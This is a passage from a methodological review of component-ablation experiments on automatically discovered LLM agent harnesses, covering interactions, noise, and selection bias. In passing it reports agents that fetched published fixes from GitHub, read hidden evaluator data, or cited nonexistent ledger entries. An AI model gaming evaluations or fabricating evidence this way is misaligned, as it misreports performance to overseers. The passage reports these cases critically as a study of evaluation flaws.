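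Two other searches that Lin and colleagues ran from the same seed partly support this reading. Both changed only the text that the model reads. Training-Free GRPO raised the score from the seed's 69.7% to 72.3%, while ACE lowered it slightly to 68.9%. Added text can therefore help the bare seed a little when a search has written it for that seed, so the evolved prompt's failure in the seed is weak evidence about prompts in general. These results don't show that the evolved prompt helps the evolved agent.

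The paper doesn't report a knockout test of the finished agent with the seed's original prompt restored. Even in the newest version, the component table has no row with three evolved components and the fourth at the seed's setting. Each round of the search ran 89 tasks twice, for 178 rollouts. At the same number per knockout, testing all four components would have needed only 712 rollouts, compared with 1,780 for the ten rounds of the search.

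### A ledger and a lessons file that need each other

Tian and colleagues removed components from finished harnesses, and their results include a clear case of synergy. Their seed harness for DeepPlanning contained a state ledger, a running record that the agent can cite in its plan. It also contained an exit gate and a checkpoint, which both depend on the ledger, and four rules that block certain actions. With Qwen3.5-9B, five rounds of search added only a file of lessons distilled from earlier runs, with advice on how to present the final plan and check hotel locations.

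The experimenters ran the full harness, removed the lessons, removed the ledger and the components that depend on it, and finally removed everything. Each score is the mean of four rollouts per task. The development tasks are the 48 that guided the search.

| Harness for Qwen3.5-9B | Development score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger and lessons (full harness) | 0.366 | 0.438 |
| Ledger without lessons | 0.317 | 0.362 |
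| Lessons without ledger | 0.278 | 0.292 |
| Neither (bare model) | 0.290 | 0.346 |

On the development tasks, removing the lessons lowers the score by 0.049 and removing the ledger lowers it by 0.088. These losses sum to 0.137, but the full harness scores only 0.076 higher than the bare model. On the held-out tasks, the losses sum to 0.222, more than twice the full harness's gain of 0.092. The interaction, which is the summed losses minus the full harness's gain, is +0.061 on the development tasks and +0.130 on the held-out tasks.

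Adding either component alone to the bare model helps little. The ledger raises the score by 0.027 and 0.016 on the two sets of tasks, both below the 0.035 that Tian and colleagues require to treat a difference as real. The lessons change the score by −0.012 and −0.054, so they appear to do harm on the held-out tasks without the ledger. The Shapley values for the held-out tasks are 0.081 for the ledger and 0.011 for the lessons. Anyone who saw only those values might discard the lessons file, although removing it from the full harness lowers the score by 0.076.

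An interaction combines four noisy scores, so it needs a higher threshold than a difference between two. If the errors are independent, the threshold is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 0.05. The development result barely exceeds that, and the held-out result easily does. The experimenters ran the two harnesses with lessons on one machine and the two without them on another, and scores on the machines differed by up to 0.03. A constant offset between the machines cancels out of the interaction, because each ledger effect compares two scores from the same machine, but it doesn't cancel out of the effect of removing the lessons.

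The comparison has other confounds. Removing the ledger also removed the exit gate and the checkpoint but apparently left the blocking rules in place, while the bare model had none of these three controls. Removing any one of them alone from the full harness made little difference, but that could also happen if the remaining controls compensated for the missing one.

Leftover instructions that refer to the deleted ledger may explain part of the synergy. After the ledger was removed, 66 of 95 final plans still contained a section reconciling the plan with it, and 61 cited ledger entries that didn't exist. Presumably, some text in the harness still directed the model to the ledger. Without the ledger, the agent delivered a plan on 98% of development tasks, almost as often as with the full harness, but the average quality of the delivered plans fell from 0.368 to 0.284. The bare model delivered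 plans on 85% of tasks, with an average quality of 0.340. This pattern fits an agent that invents evidence because its instructions require it. If so, removing only the ledger overstates its contribution, and removing the leftover instructions too would give a smaller and fairer figure.

The example also shows that an add-one effect depends on what the seed already contains. The seed contained the ledger, and adding the lessons file to it had an effect of +0.049 on the development tasks. Since the search discovered nothing else, this is also the file's knockout effect. If the search had started from the bare model, the file's add-one effect would have been −0.012, and a search that judged edits one at a time would probably have rejected it.

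### NanoHarness, a hand-built comparison

Components also interact in harnesses built by hand. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ADAS, built a modular harness this way. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal coding agent that works through shell commands, and wrote separate modules that can be switched on or off. The modules cover file tools, compression of long histories, planning, on-demand skills and subagents (helper agents with their own fresh history). The subagents come in a general version and one specialised for the benchmark. With everything switched on, the harness is called NanoHarness.

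They tested each module alone, then all of them together, on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch. The table lists the effects for which they give exact figures.

| Change from mini-SWE-agent, in points | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| File tools alone | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Specialised subagents alone | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| History compression alone | −4.86 | −3.85 |
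| Everything together (NanoHarness) | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and skills also helped when added alone, and general subagents hurt. With Qwen3.7-Max, even the sign of the overall interaction is uncertain without the exact effect of every module. The individual gains of the best two modules sum to 10.48 points, above the joint gain of 7.37, which on its own would suggest redundancy. Including history compression lowers the sum to 5.62, below the joint gain, and the full sum also depends on the remaining modules. Leaving out the harmful parts makes the sum misleading, as it does for the four evolved components on Terminal-Bench 2.

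Steps per task are more informative, because exact figures exist for every module. With Qwen3.7-Max, mini-SWE-agent takes 104 steps on average. Adding the change from each separate module to that baseline predicts 98 steps for NanoHarness, but it takes 134. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the prediction is 156 steps and it takes 204. Compression alone shortened runs sharply, to 62 steps with Qwen3.7-Max and 54 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but this effect seems to have mostly disappeared in the full harness. One possible reason is that subagents keep much of their work out of the main agent's history, which leaves less to compress.

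If that is right, compression may hurt NanoHarness much less than its add-one effect suggests, and it could even help. Hu and colleagues say the good modules in the full harness outweigh the bad ones. That is plausible, but the harness might score even higher without compression, and only removing compression from NanoHarness would show whether it does.

### How many configurations each design needs

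Measuring every interaction would require testing every possible combination of components, and the number of combinations doubles with each new component. Other designs test fewer combinations but lose some information. The table shows the number of distinct harnesses each design requires, including the seed or the finished agent where needed.

| Design | Configurations for $n$ components | $n = 4$ | $n = 12$ |
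|---|---|---|---|
| Knockouts | $n + 1$ | 5 | 13 |
| Knockouts and add-one tests | $2n + 2$ | 10 | 26 |
| Single components and all pairs | $1 + n(n+1)/2$ | 11 | 79 |
| Full factorial (every combination) | $2^n$ | 16 | 4,096 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | at most $20(n-1) + 2$ | 16 (every combination) | 222 |
| Removal in $g$ groups | $g + 1$ | 3 (two groups) | 4 (three groups) |
| One path in a fixed order | $n + 1$ | 5 | 13 |
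| One path, best change first | $1 + n(n+1)/2$ | 11 | 79 |

Running both knockout and add-one tests can detect interactions with relatively few runs. If a component has the same effect in both, its interactions are either small or cancel out. If the effects differ, the component interacts with at least one other, but the tests don't show which. Testing every pair of components added to the seed agent can show which ones interact there, but it can miss interactions that appear only when most of the harness is in place. An experimenter can look for those by removing each pair from the finished agent, which takes the same number of runs.

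With four components, a full factorial design, which tests all 16 combinations, is realistic. Lin and colleagues had already tested six of them: the seed, the finished agent and the four single additions. Testing the other ten at two rollouts per task would have taken 1,780 rollouts, the same number as the search used.

The design also uses its data efficiently, because each component is present in half of the rollouts and absent from the other half. With $R$ rollouts in total, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the average effect of a component over all combinations has variance $4\sigma^2/R$. A knockout effect has variance $2(n+1)\sigma^2/R$ when the experimenter spreads the same $R$ rollouts evenly over $n+1$ harnesses. For four components, these variances are $4\sigma^2/R$ and $10\sigma^2/R$. However, the average includes many harnesses that lack several components and that no one would use,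 so it doesn't replace the knockout for deciding what to delete.

Estimating Shapley values from random orders is worthwhile when there are too many components for a factorial design. The experimenter picks an order, adds the components to the seed one by one, records how much each one changes the score, and repeats with new orders. Some orders add a skill to the harness before the script it calls, which lowers the score because the reference is broken. To avoid this, the experimenter can use only orders in which each component comes after whatever it needs, or treat the skill and its script as one component. Both choices change the resulting values, so the report of the experiment has to state which one it used.

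Removing components in groups is the way to find redundancy with the least extra testing. After a round of knockouts, the experimenter tests one more configuration, with every component whose effect was near zero removed. If the score holds, the whole group can go, but if it falls, some of the components were redundant with each other, as the two editors are. This guards against the most damaging misreading of knockout results, which is to assume that components with little effect when removed one at a time can all be removed together.

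Removing components in groups can also help find the one that matters. If a single component out of 12 accounts for the entire gain, removing half of the remaining candidates at each stage finds it in about four stages. This method fails if the two redundant editors fall into different halves, because removing either half then changes nothing. A group can even include everything a search added. When Tian and colleagues removed everything the search had added to the harness for Qwen3.5-4B, the held-out score fell from 0.314 to 0.187. This drop measures the total contribution of the additions on new tasks, but not how much each one contributed.

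The same problem can arise within a single component. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the agent must recover a database from a damaged log, and the seed succeeded in one of two rollouts. Lin and colleagues traced a later success to four of eight rules the search had added in its second round. These rules catch successive steps of the same mistake, so deleting one might make no difference even though deleting all four brings the failure back.

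A path from the seed to the final agent changes one component at a time. Chris Fawcett and Holger Hoos developed this approach to explain algorithm configurations, in which a program has automatically tuned many of a solver's settings. At each step, their method tries every remaining change and keeps the one that improves performance most. The gains along the path sum to the joint gain, and the path often shows quickly whether a few changes produce most of it.

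The credit a component receives on a path depends on the order in which components are added. The first of the two editors to be added receives 10 points and the second receives 0, while the first note tool receives 0 and the second receives 10. Choosing the best change at each step also favours components whose noisy scores happened to be high, so early gains tend to be overestimated unless the experimenter measures them again.

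The history of a search is a path of this kind, and it needs no extra runs if the search scored each version afresh. In the search for Qwen3.5-4B, the development score rose from 0.204 to 0.221 in the second round, when the lessons file was added, but removing the file from the final harness lowered the score by 0.067. Both figures are noisy, and the knockout used only two rollouts per task, but the larger effect on removal is consistent with later components relying on the file.

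## When is a measured drop larger than the noise?

A knockout compares two scores, but two scores usually differ even when the agent is unchanged. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, ran design searches on agents that control simulated robots. One design, which AFlow found for the navigation agent SmartWay, had success rates of 43%, 32% and 41% in three passes over the same episodes. If someone had removed a useless component between the first two passes, it would have appeared to contribute 11 points.

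The original SmartWay agent averaged 29.7% on those episodes, so a single pass of the new design could have shown a gain anywhere from 2 to 13 points. A SmartWay design from another search varied almost as much, scoring 32%, 35% and 26%.

### Where the error comes from

Much of this variation comes from randomness in the model's choice of words. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, doesn't fully prevent it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran the same setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst scores were up to 6 points apart, and even at temperature zero the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. More rollouts reduce this kind of error.

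The error that comes from the choice of tasks shrinks only with more tasks, not with more rollouts. The 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 are a small sample of command-line work, and a component may matter more on them than on other tasks. An experimenter can ignore this error in a claim about only those 89 tasks, but has to allow for it in a claim about command-line work in general.

Scores also drift over time, by up to 0.05 between nights in the experiments of Tian and colleagues. On one machine, the score of an unchanged model moved by up to 0.035 within seven hours. If the full agent runs on Monday and the knockout on Tuesday, the measured drop includes the drift between the two days, however many rollouts there are. Running both versions in the same session, preferably alternating between them, removes most of the drift from the comparison.

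Defective tasks are harder to deal with because the defects are the same in every run. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems (16% of the benchmark), had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

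An agent usually fails a task whose tests reject correct solutions, with or without the component, so the task adds nothing to the drop but still counts in the denominator. If 16% of tasks are like this, removing a component that adds 5 points on sound tasks lowers the overall score by only about 4.2 points. Problems that the model memorized in training shrink the drop in the same way, because the model solves them with any harness. Flawed tests can also inflate the drop if the search has added a component tailored to their quirks.

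Repeating a faulty evaluation may reproduce the error instead of revealing it. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) began with a harness search whose gain had held up on a second batch of questions. Later audits found that the program had sent the model the reference answer to every question in both batches. Xu and Chen then inserted six defects into an evaluation pipeline, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, a repeat through the same pipeline reproduced the distortion.

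Reading the rollouts is a better check. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and cut off the network. The SmartWay design that scored 43% also had improper access: it read its distance to the goal from the evaluator, which a real robot couldn't do, and Zhou and colleagues excluded it from their claims.

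### The standard error of a difference

The standard error of a drop is the typical size of its random error. As a rule of thumb, noise alone could easily produce a drop smaller than two standard errors.

The simplest formula treats every rollout as an independent draw. If two agents have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ over $N_1$ and $N_2$ rollouts, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{N_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{N_2}}.$$

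This ignores the fact that both agents attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are easy and others nearly impossible, and the formula counts that variation as noise although it affects both scores alike. Comparing the agents task by task removes it. Let $p_x$ be an agent's chance of success at task $x$, and let the within-task variance $w$ be the average of $p_x(1-p_x)$ over the $n$ tasks. It is zero for an agent that either always solves or always fails each task, and it can't exceed 0.25. With $k_1$ and $k_2$ rollouts per task,

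$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{w_1}{k_1} + \frac{w_2}{k_2}\right)}.$$

This is the error for a claim about the benchmark's own tasks. For a claim about similar tasks in general, the parentheses must also include a term for how much the component's true effect varies from task to task. Dividing the standard deviation of the $n$ per-task differences in mean success by $\sqrt{n}$ directly gives an error that includes all of these terms.

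With one rollout per task on each side, only tasks whose outcomes differ between the two sides contribute to the measured difference. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses $(q - \Delta^2)/n$ as the variance of this difference, where $n$ is the number of tasks, $q$ is the share of tasks whose outcomes differ, and $\Delta$ is the true difference in success rate.

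Suppose the full agent solves 8 of 89 tasks that the reduced agent fails, while the reduced agent solves 3 that the full agent fails. The drop is five tasks, or 5.6 points, with a standard error of 3.7 points. McNemar's exact test, the usual one for such data, gives a 23% probability that 11 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3, so this drop is weak evidence that the component helps.

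### Two tasks on Terminal-Bench 2

The component table from Lin and colleagues reports differences of this size. The 2.2-point gain for middleware, for example, is two tasks. The search used at least two rollouts per task, but the component rows seem to come from only one. All four rows convert to whole numbers of tasks at every difficulty level, whereas the rows for the seed and the finished agent include half tasks. With two rollouts per task, at least one of the 12 figures in those four rows would almost certainly have ended in a half.

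Taking a success rate of 0.7, with one rollout per task for the variant and two for the seed, the unpaired standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{89} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{178}} \approx 0.059,$$

or 5.9 points. That is slightly optimistic, because the seed's two rollouts at the same task aren't really independent.

Reruns of other agents give a plausible value for $w$ in the paired formula. Two rollouts at task $x$ have different outcomes with probability $2p_x(1-p_x)$, so $w$ is half the share of tasks whose outcome changes when an unchanged agent runs again. Liu and Han measured a median share of 13% on hard SWE-bench tasks, which gives a $w$ of about 0.065. With a slightly more cautious $w$ of 0.08, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.08 + 0.04)/89} \approx 0.037$, or 3.7 points.

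| Component added to the seed | Effect, in points | Effect in standard errors | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5.6 | 1.5 | −1.6 to 12.8 |
| Tools | +3.3 | 0.9 | −3.9 to 10.5 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | 0.6 | −5.0 to 9.4 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | −0.6 | −9.5 to 4.9 |

Even under the more favourable formula, every interval includes zero. The table doesn't support a ranking either, since memory is only 3.4 points ahead of middleware and the difference between two single-rollout variants has a standard error of about 4.2. The evidence is better for the whole harness, because the finished agent and the seed both had two rollouts per task and their difference of 7.3 points has a standard error of about 3.0. Part of that gain may still come from how the search chose its winner.

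The same formula shows how many rollouts a knockout needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop at the usual 5% significance level, the true drop has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With equal numbers of rollouts for both agents, that means

$$k \approx \frac{2w\,(2.8)^2}{n\,\Delta^2}.$$

For 89 tasks and $w = 0.08$:

| True drop | Rollouts per task | Rollouts per harness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 178 |
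| 5 points | 6 | 534 |
| 3 points | 16 | 1,424 |
| 2 points | 36 | 3,204 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed to detect it. Reliably measuring a two-point drop from removing a single component would take more than the 1,780 rollouts used in the entire ten-round search that found the component.

An experimenter who tests several components can use fewer rollouts by giving more of them to the full agent than to any one reduced agent, because the full agent's score enters every comparison. For $m$ components and a fixed total, the errors are smallest when the full agent gets $\sqrt{m}$ times as many rollouts as each reduced agent, which is twice as many for four components.

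### Measuring the noise before the components

Tian and colleagues measured the noise of their benchmark by running 26 configurations four times each and comparing only runs from the same night. Across configurations, the standard deviation of the score for one full pass over the tasks had a median of 0.023 and a maximum of 0.042. Individual passes of the same configuration could differ by much more. One configuration scored 0.171, 0.096, 0.176 and 0.190.

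From the median they set the smallest difference between two configurations that they would treat as real:

| Passes per configuration | Smallest resolvable difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.025 |

These thresholds are close to two standard errors of the difference, $2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma = 0.023$ and $m$ is the number of passes. Most comparisons used four passes, so the working threshold was 0.035.

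The threshold is better at preventing false alarms than at detecting real effects. If removing a component truly lowered the score by 0.035, the measured drop would fall below the threshold in about half of all experiments. An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true effect of about 0.046. For a configuration as noisy as the noisiest of the 26, two standard errors would be 0.059. The threshold also differs between benchmarks. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web-navigation tasks, one pass had a standard deviation of about 0.045, and the threshold for four passes rose to 0.064.

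### Rerunning the unchanged agent

Formulas for noise leave out some sources of variation, such as an overloaded server that causes many tasks to fail together. A direct check is to rerun the unchanged agent and see how much its score changes.

Liu and Han used this control to compare three widely used coding harnesses: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They ran seven models in each harness on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. Switching to another harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

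With the model HY4-Preview, the three harnesses solved 23, 26 and 21 tasks in the first round. From that round alone, mini-SWE-agent seemed to beat OpenCode by 11 points, but in the second round each harness solved 24. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent in both rounds, solving 27 tasks each time while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and then 20.

A knockout study can use a sham knockout, which removes nothing, as a control. The experimenter runs the full agent a second time, under the same conditions as the reduced agents, and computes the "drop" from the first run to the second. If this drop is as large as the drops from real removals, the study can't distinguish the components' effects from noise. The sham drop also varies randomly, so several sham runs are better than one.

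The control also helps prevent overinterpreting results on individual tasks. Liu and Han found that the tasks only one harness solved differed from one run to the next. Most of the tasks that an agent "can no longer solve" after a knockout may therefore be ones it solves only some of the time.

### Why a winning score is too high

A search scores many candidates and keeps the best. The winning score is probably too high because a candidate with good luck is more likely to win, an upward bias called selection optimism.

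Tian and colleagues give an upper limit for the average error in the selected candidate's score. Suppose $K$ candidates have true scores $\mu_k$ and measured scores $X_k = \mu_k + \varepsilon_k$, where each error $\varepsilon_k$ averages zero. The search keeps the candidate $k^*$ with the highest measured score. The error in its score, $\varepsilon_{k^*}$, can't exceed the largest of all the errors, $M$, so an upper limit on the average of $M$ also applies to the average of $\varepsilon_{k^*}$.

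Assume that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, in the precise sense that $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\varepsilon_k}] \le e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}$ for every $\lambda$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda M}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda\varepsilon_k}\bigr] \;\le\; K e^{\lambda^2 s^2/2}.$$

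The leftmost step is Jensen's inequality, and the middle one holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \ln K/\lambda + \lambda s^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K}/s$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[X_{k^*} - \mu_{k^*}\bigr] \le s\sqrt{2\ln K}.$$

With one pass per candidate, $s$ is 0.023, and the limit for 10 to 30 candidates is 0.05 to 0.06. With four passes per candidate, the limit halves to between 0.025 and 0.030.

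The actual bias is usually smaller. For four candidates, $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ is 1.67, but Hu and Tang point out that the largest of four independent normal errors averages only 1.03 standard deviations. The bias also shrinks when some candidates really are better, because they can win without luck. In Hu and Tang's model, true effects have a spread $\tau$, the candidates' separate errors have a standard deviation $e$, and the best candidate's score is too high by

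$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + e^2}}$$

on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the average largest value among $K$ standard normal draws. If the candidates are all equally good, this is $\kappa_K e$. If their true spread is twice the noise, it is less than half of that.

Hu and Tang also measured the bias in complete searches. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions per round, and kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. With a set of 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These were short text tasks with a single prompt to edit, so the size of the bias may be different for agents.

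The same rule can fill a harness with components that do nothing. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments were real improvements. Suppose an edit truly lowers the score by one standard error. The search accepts it only if measurement error raises the score by more than that. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors, so the accepted edit looks, on average, like a gain of about half a standard error. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested in full runs reliably beat simple keep-if-better.

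Selection optimism is a particular danger for knockouts because it inflates only the full agent's score. If the experimenter uses the winning score as $S(A)$ and scores the reduced agents in new runs, an excess of $b$ in the winning score adds $b$ to every knockout effect. An inert component then appears to contribute $b$, and the sum of the effects of $m$ components is too high by $mb$.

In Tian and colleagues' search for a Qwen3.5-4B harness, the candidate they kept in round 10 first scored 0.327, but it scored 0.288 when they measured it again. If they had used the first score as the reference, removing a component that does nothing would have appeared to lower the score by 0.039, which is above their threshold for a real difference. They therefore remeasured the harness after every accepted edit. In an earlier search without this step, they kept one lucky score as the reference and then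 rejected eight candidates in a row.

Lin and colleagues' 77.0% may also be too high if the harness was selected for that score. With two rollouts per task, one harness's score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the highest-scoring of ten equally good harnesses were selected, its score would be too high by about 3.3 points on average. The harnesses weren't equally good, so the real excess is probably smaller, but a knockout study of this agent should still begin by scoring the full agent again.

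New rollouts on the same tasks remove only the bias from lucky rollouts. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the bias came mostly from which questions the search used, so a rerun on the same 16 questions would have given nearly the same inflated score. Removing this bias requires held-out tasks. Scoring the first and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

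### Testing several components at once

Each extra knockout is another chance for a false positive. If an experimenter runs independent tests on 12 inert components at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" effect is about 46%.

Holm's method is a common correction for multiple tests. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The two smallest pass, 0.03 fails, and 0.04 doesn't count as significant because the procedure has already stopped. The method works even when the tests are related, as they are when several knockouts are compared with the same full-agent score.

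In *YouRA*, Woo, Lee and Huang (2026) applied this correction to a hand-built agent that turns a research topic into a finished paper. They removed four components in turn: a shared record of hypotheses and evidence, a separate controller model, access to external tools, and a procedure for learning from failures. They ran every version with three Claude models on the same ten tasks, which gave 30 matched comparisons per component. Four language models graded the papers from 1 to 10.

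| Component removed | Drop with Sonnet 4.5 | Drop with Sonnet 4.6 | Drop with Opus 4.5 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | 1.32 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Controller | 1.82 | 0.35 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| External tools | 1.37 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 1.13 |
| Learning from failures | 1.12 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Woo and colleagues tested each drop by flipping the signs of the 30 differences at random. If a component has no effect, a positive difference is as likely as a negative one, so random flips should often produce a mean drop as large as the measured one. The flips rarely did, and all four drops remained significant after Holm's correction.

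But the drops didn't differ reliably from one another. Ranking two components means comparing their drops, and the full agent's score cancels out of that comparison:

$$\Delta_i - \Delta_j = S(A_{-j}) - S(A_{-i}).$$

The remaining gap is between two reduced agents. Three of the mean drops are within 0.01 of each other, and their order changes with the model. Removing the controller caused the largest drop with Sonnet 4.5 and the smallest with Sonnet 4.6.

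The "most important component" in a knockout table is picked because its noisy score fell the most, so its drop is probably overstated. Showing that two components differ requires a test of the difference between their drops, even when one drop is significant and the other isn't.

### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean "no effect"

A result can be non-significant because the component is useless or because the experiment is too small. The interval for middleware's effect on Terminal-Bench 2 runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of more than 9, so middleware could be harmful, have no effect, or produce the finished agent's entire gain.

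Woo and colleagues estimate 317 cases of fabricated or incorrect content in papers from their agent and 298 in papers from a rival, with a 95% interval for the difference from 45 fewer to 86 more. They are careful to describe this as a lack of evidence for a difference, which is weaker than evidence that the two agents are equal.

When Tian and colleagues removed the exit gate from the harness for Qwen3.5-9B, the held-out score fell by 0.028, which is below their threshold. But a 95% interval based on their median noise runs from a drop of about 0.06 to a very slight gain, so the true loss could be almost as large as the 0.076 measured when they removed the lessons file.

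To show that a component hardly matters, the experimenter has to choose the largest acceptable loss and then show that the true loss is smaller. Liu and Han did this for harnesses by checking whether the 90% interval of a difference lay entirely within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero. On the 445 scorable tasks outside the hardest group, 8 of 12 differences between two harnesses on one model were within 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2, so they could rule out an average difference of more than 2 points.

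Showing that a component has little effect takes many rollouts per task on a smaller benchmark. With 89 tasks and $w = 0.08$, each harness needs about 28 rollouts per task for an 80% chance of showing that removing an inert component lowers the score by less than 2 points. Ruling out a 5-point drop takes about five rollouts per task.

Small effects can also add up. If five components each contribute 1.5 points, probably none of their effects would reach significance in a study of ordinary size. A developer who deleted all five for that reason would lose 7.5 points if the effects add together. Removing the components as a group, which can also reveal redundancy, makes the loss much easier to detect.

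## What have component tests of discovered agents found?

In the navigation agent MapGPT, one small edit accounts for nearly all of the gain from a design search. In other agents, several components share the gain, or the tests are too noisy to show which components produced it. This evidence comes from four groups that ran different experiments. Zhou and colleagues added discovered components to the seed agent one at a time. Tian and colleagues removed components from finished harnesses, as did Xu and colleagues. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one discovered component both by adding it and by removing it.

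### Single edits to robot agents

Zhou and colleagues started their searches from three complete published agents rather than a bare seed. MapGPT and SmartWay follow route instructions through simulated buildings, and ExploreEQA explores a building to answer a question about it. All three use GPT-5-mini. They searched with adapted versions of ADAS and AFlow, and with a new procedure called KDLoop, which records confirmed and refuted edits.

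Each add-one test inserted one surviving edit into the seed and ran the result three times on held-out episodes. There were 216 episodes for MapGPT and 100 for each of the other two.

| Agent and seed score | Edit added alone | Search that found it | Success rate | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, 39.4% | Action concept | KDLoop | 45.1% | +5.7 |
| | Elevation deadband | AFlow | 44.6% | +5.2 |
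| | Stop gate | KDLoop | 39.7% | +0.3 |
| | Decision rules | AFlow | 39.2% | −0.2 |
| | History tags | AFlow | 35.8% | −3.6 |
| SmartWay, 27.7% | Arrival critic | ADAS | 28.7% | +1.0 |
| | Three-sample vote | ADAS | 20.7% | −7.0 |
| ExploreEQA, 44.3% | Answer prior | KDLoop | 46.3% | +2.0 |
| | Sentinel prompt | KDLoop | 46.0% | +1.7 |
| | Sentinel filter | KDLoop | 45.0% | +0.7 |
| | Letter-max | KDLoop | 43.7% | −0.6 |

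AFlow's version of MapGPT gained 6.6 points with all of its edits, and KDLoop's gained 5.6. In each version, one edit alone gained about as much. Both of these edits change how the agent processes its observations. AFlow's edit, the elevation deadband, makes the agent ignore small differences in elevation, which are often noise. KDLoop's edit, the action concept, combines a similar tolerance with new descriptions of headings. The new descriptions probably added little to its 5.7 points, because AFlow's edit gained nearly as much without them. The two searches also found this tolerance independently and implemented it differently, which makes a lucky result less likely.

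Zhou and colleagues ran significance tests only on complete candidates. The 95% interval for the effect was 1.9 to 11.4 points for AFlow's candidate and 1.1 to 10.0 for KDLoop's. A single edit with a similar effect on the same episodes should have a similar interval, so both observation edits probably help, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. With an interval that wide, the loss from the history tags could be due to chance.

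AFlow's three edits add up to 1.4 points when tested separately, 5.2 less than their joint gain. The history tags may hurt the seed when added alone but do no harm, or even help, once the other edits are present. The gap is only suggestive, however, because its standard error, estimated from the spread between passes, is nearly 3 points. Removing the tags from AFlow's finished agent would test this explanation directly. KDLoop's two edits show no such gap. Their separate effects total 6.0 points, close to their joint gain of 5.6.

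Component tests can also explain why a discovered agent performs worse. ADAS produced a version of SmartWay that gained 4.0 points on the search episodes but lost 9.0 on held-out ones (interval −15.0 to −3.0). The three-sample vote alone lost 7.0 points, while the arrival critic did no visible harm.

No single edit dominates in ExploreEQA. The four effects sum to 3.8 points, close to the complete candidate's gain of 3.3. But the interval for that gain runs from −3.0 to 9.7, so there may be no real gain to attribute to the edits.

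Zhou and colleagues then tried three of the edits on two physical robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the Hello Robot Stretch 3, which has wheels and an arm. Each version of an agent attempted 48 episodes, split evenly between the two robots and between a laboratory and a dining space. MapGPT succeeded 18 times without the action concept and 24 times with it. Its successes rose from 13 to 18 on the Stretch and from 5 to 6 on the Go2. ExploreEQA succeeded 20 times unmodified, 19 times with the answer prior and 20 times with the sentinel prompt.

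The MapGPT result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points from a single run. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval from about −7 to +32 points. Zhou and colleagues reasonably call this directional evidence. The gain agrees with the simulator result but wouldn't establish the benefit by itself.

### Tools, lessons and enforcement in travel planning

Tian and colleagues removed components from the finished harnesses of two models on DeepPlanning. The table gives the changes in score on the 48 search tasks, where the full harness scored 0.264 with Qwen3.5-4B and 0.366 with Qwen3.5-9B. Results are means of four rollouts per task for the 9B model and two for the 4B model, except that the 4B exit gate result also uses four. Differences below 0.05 for the 4B model and 0.035 for the 9B model count as noise.

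| Component removed | Origin | Change with 4B | Change with 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tools | Search | −0.071 | not present |
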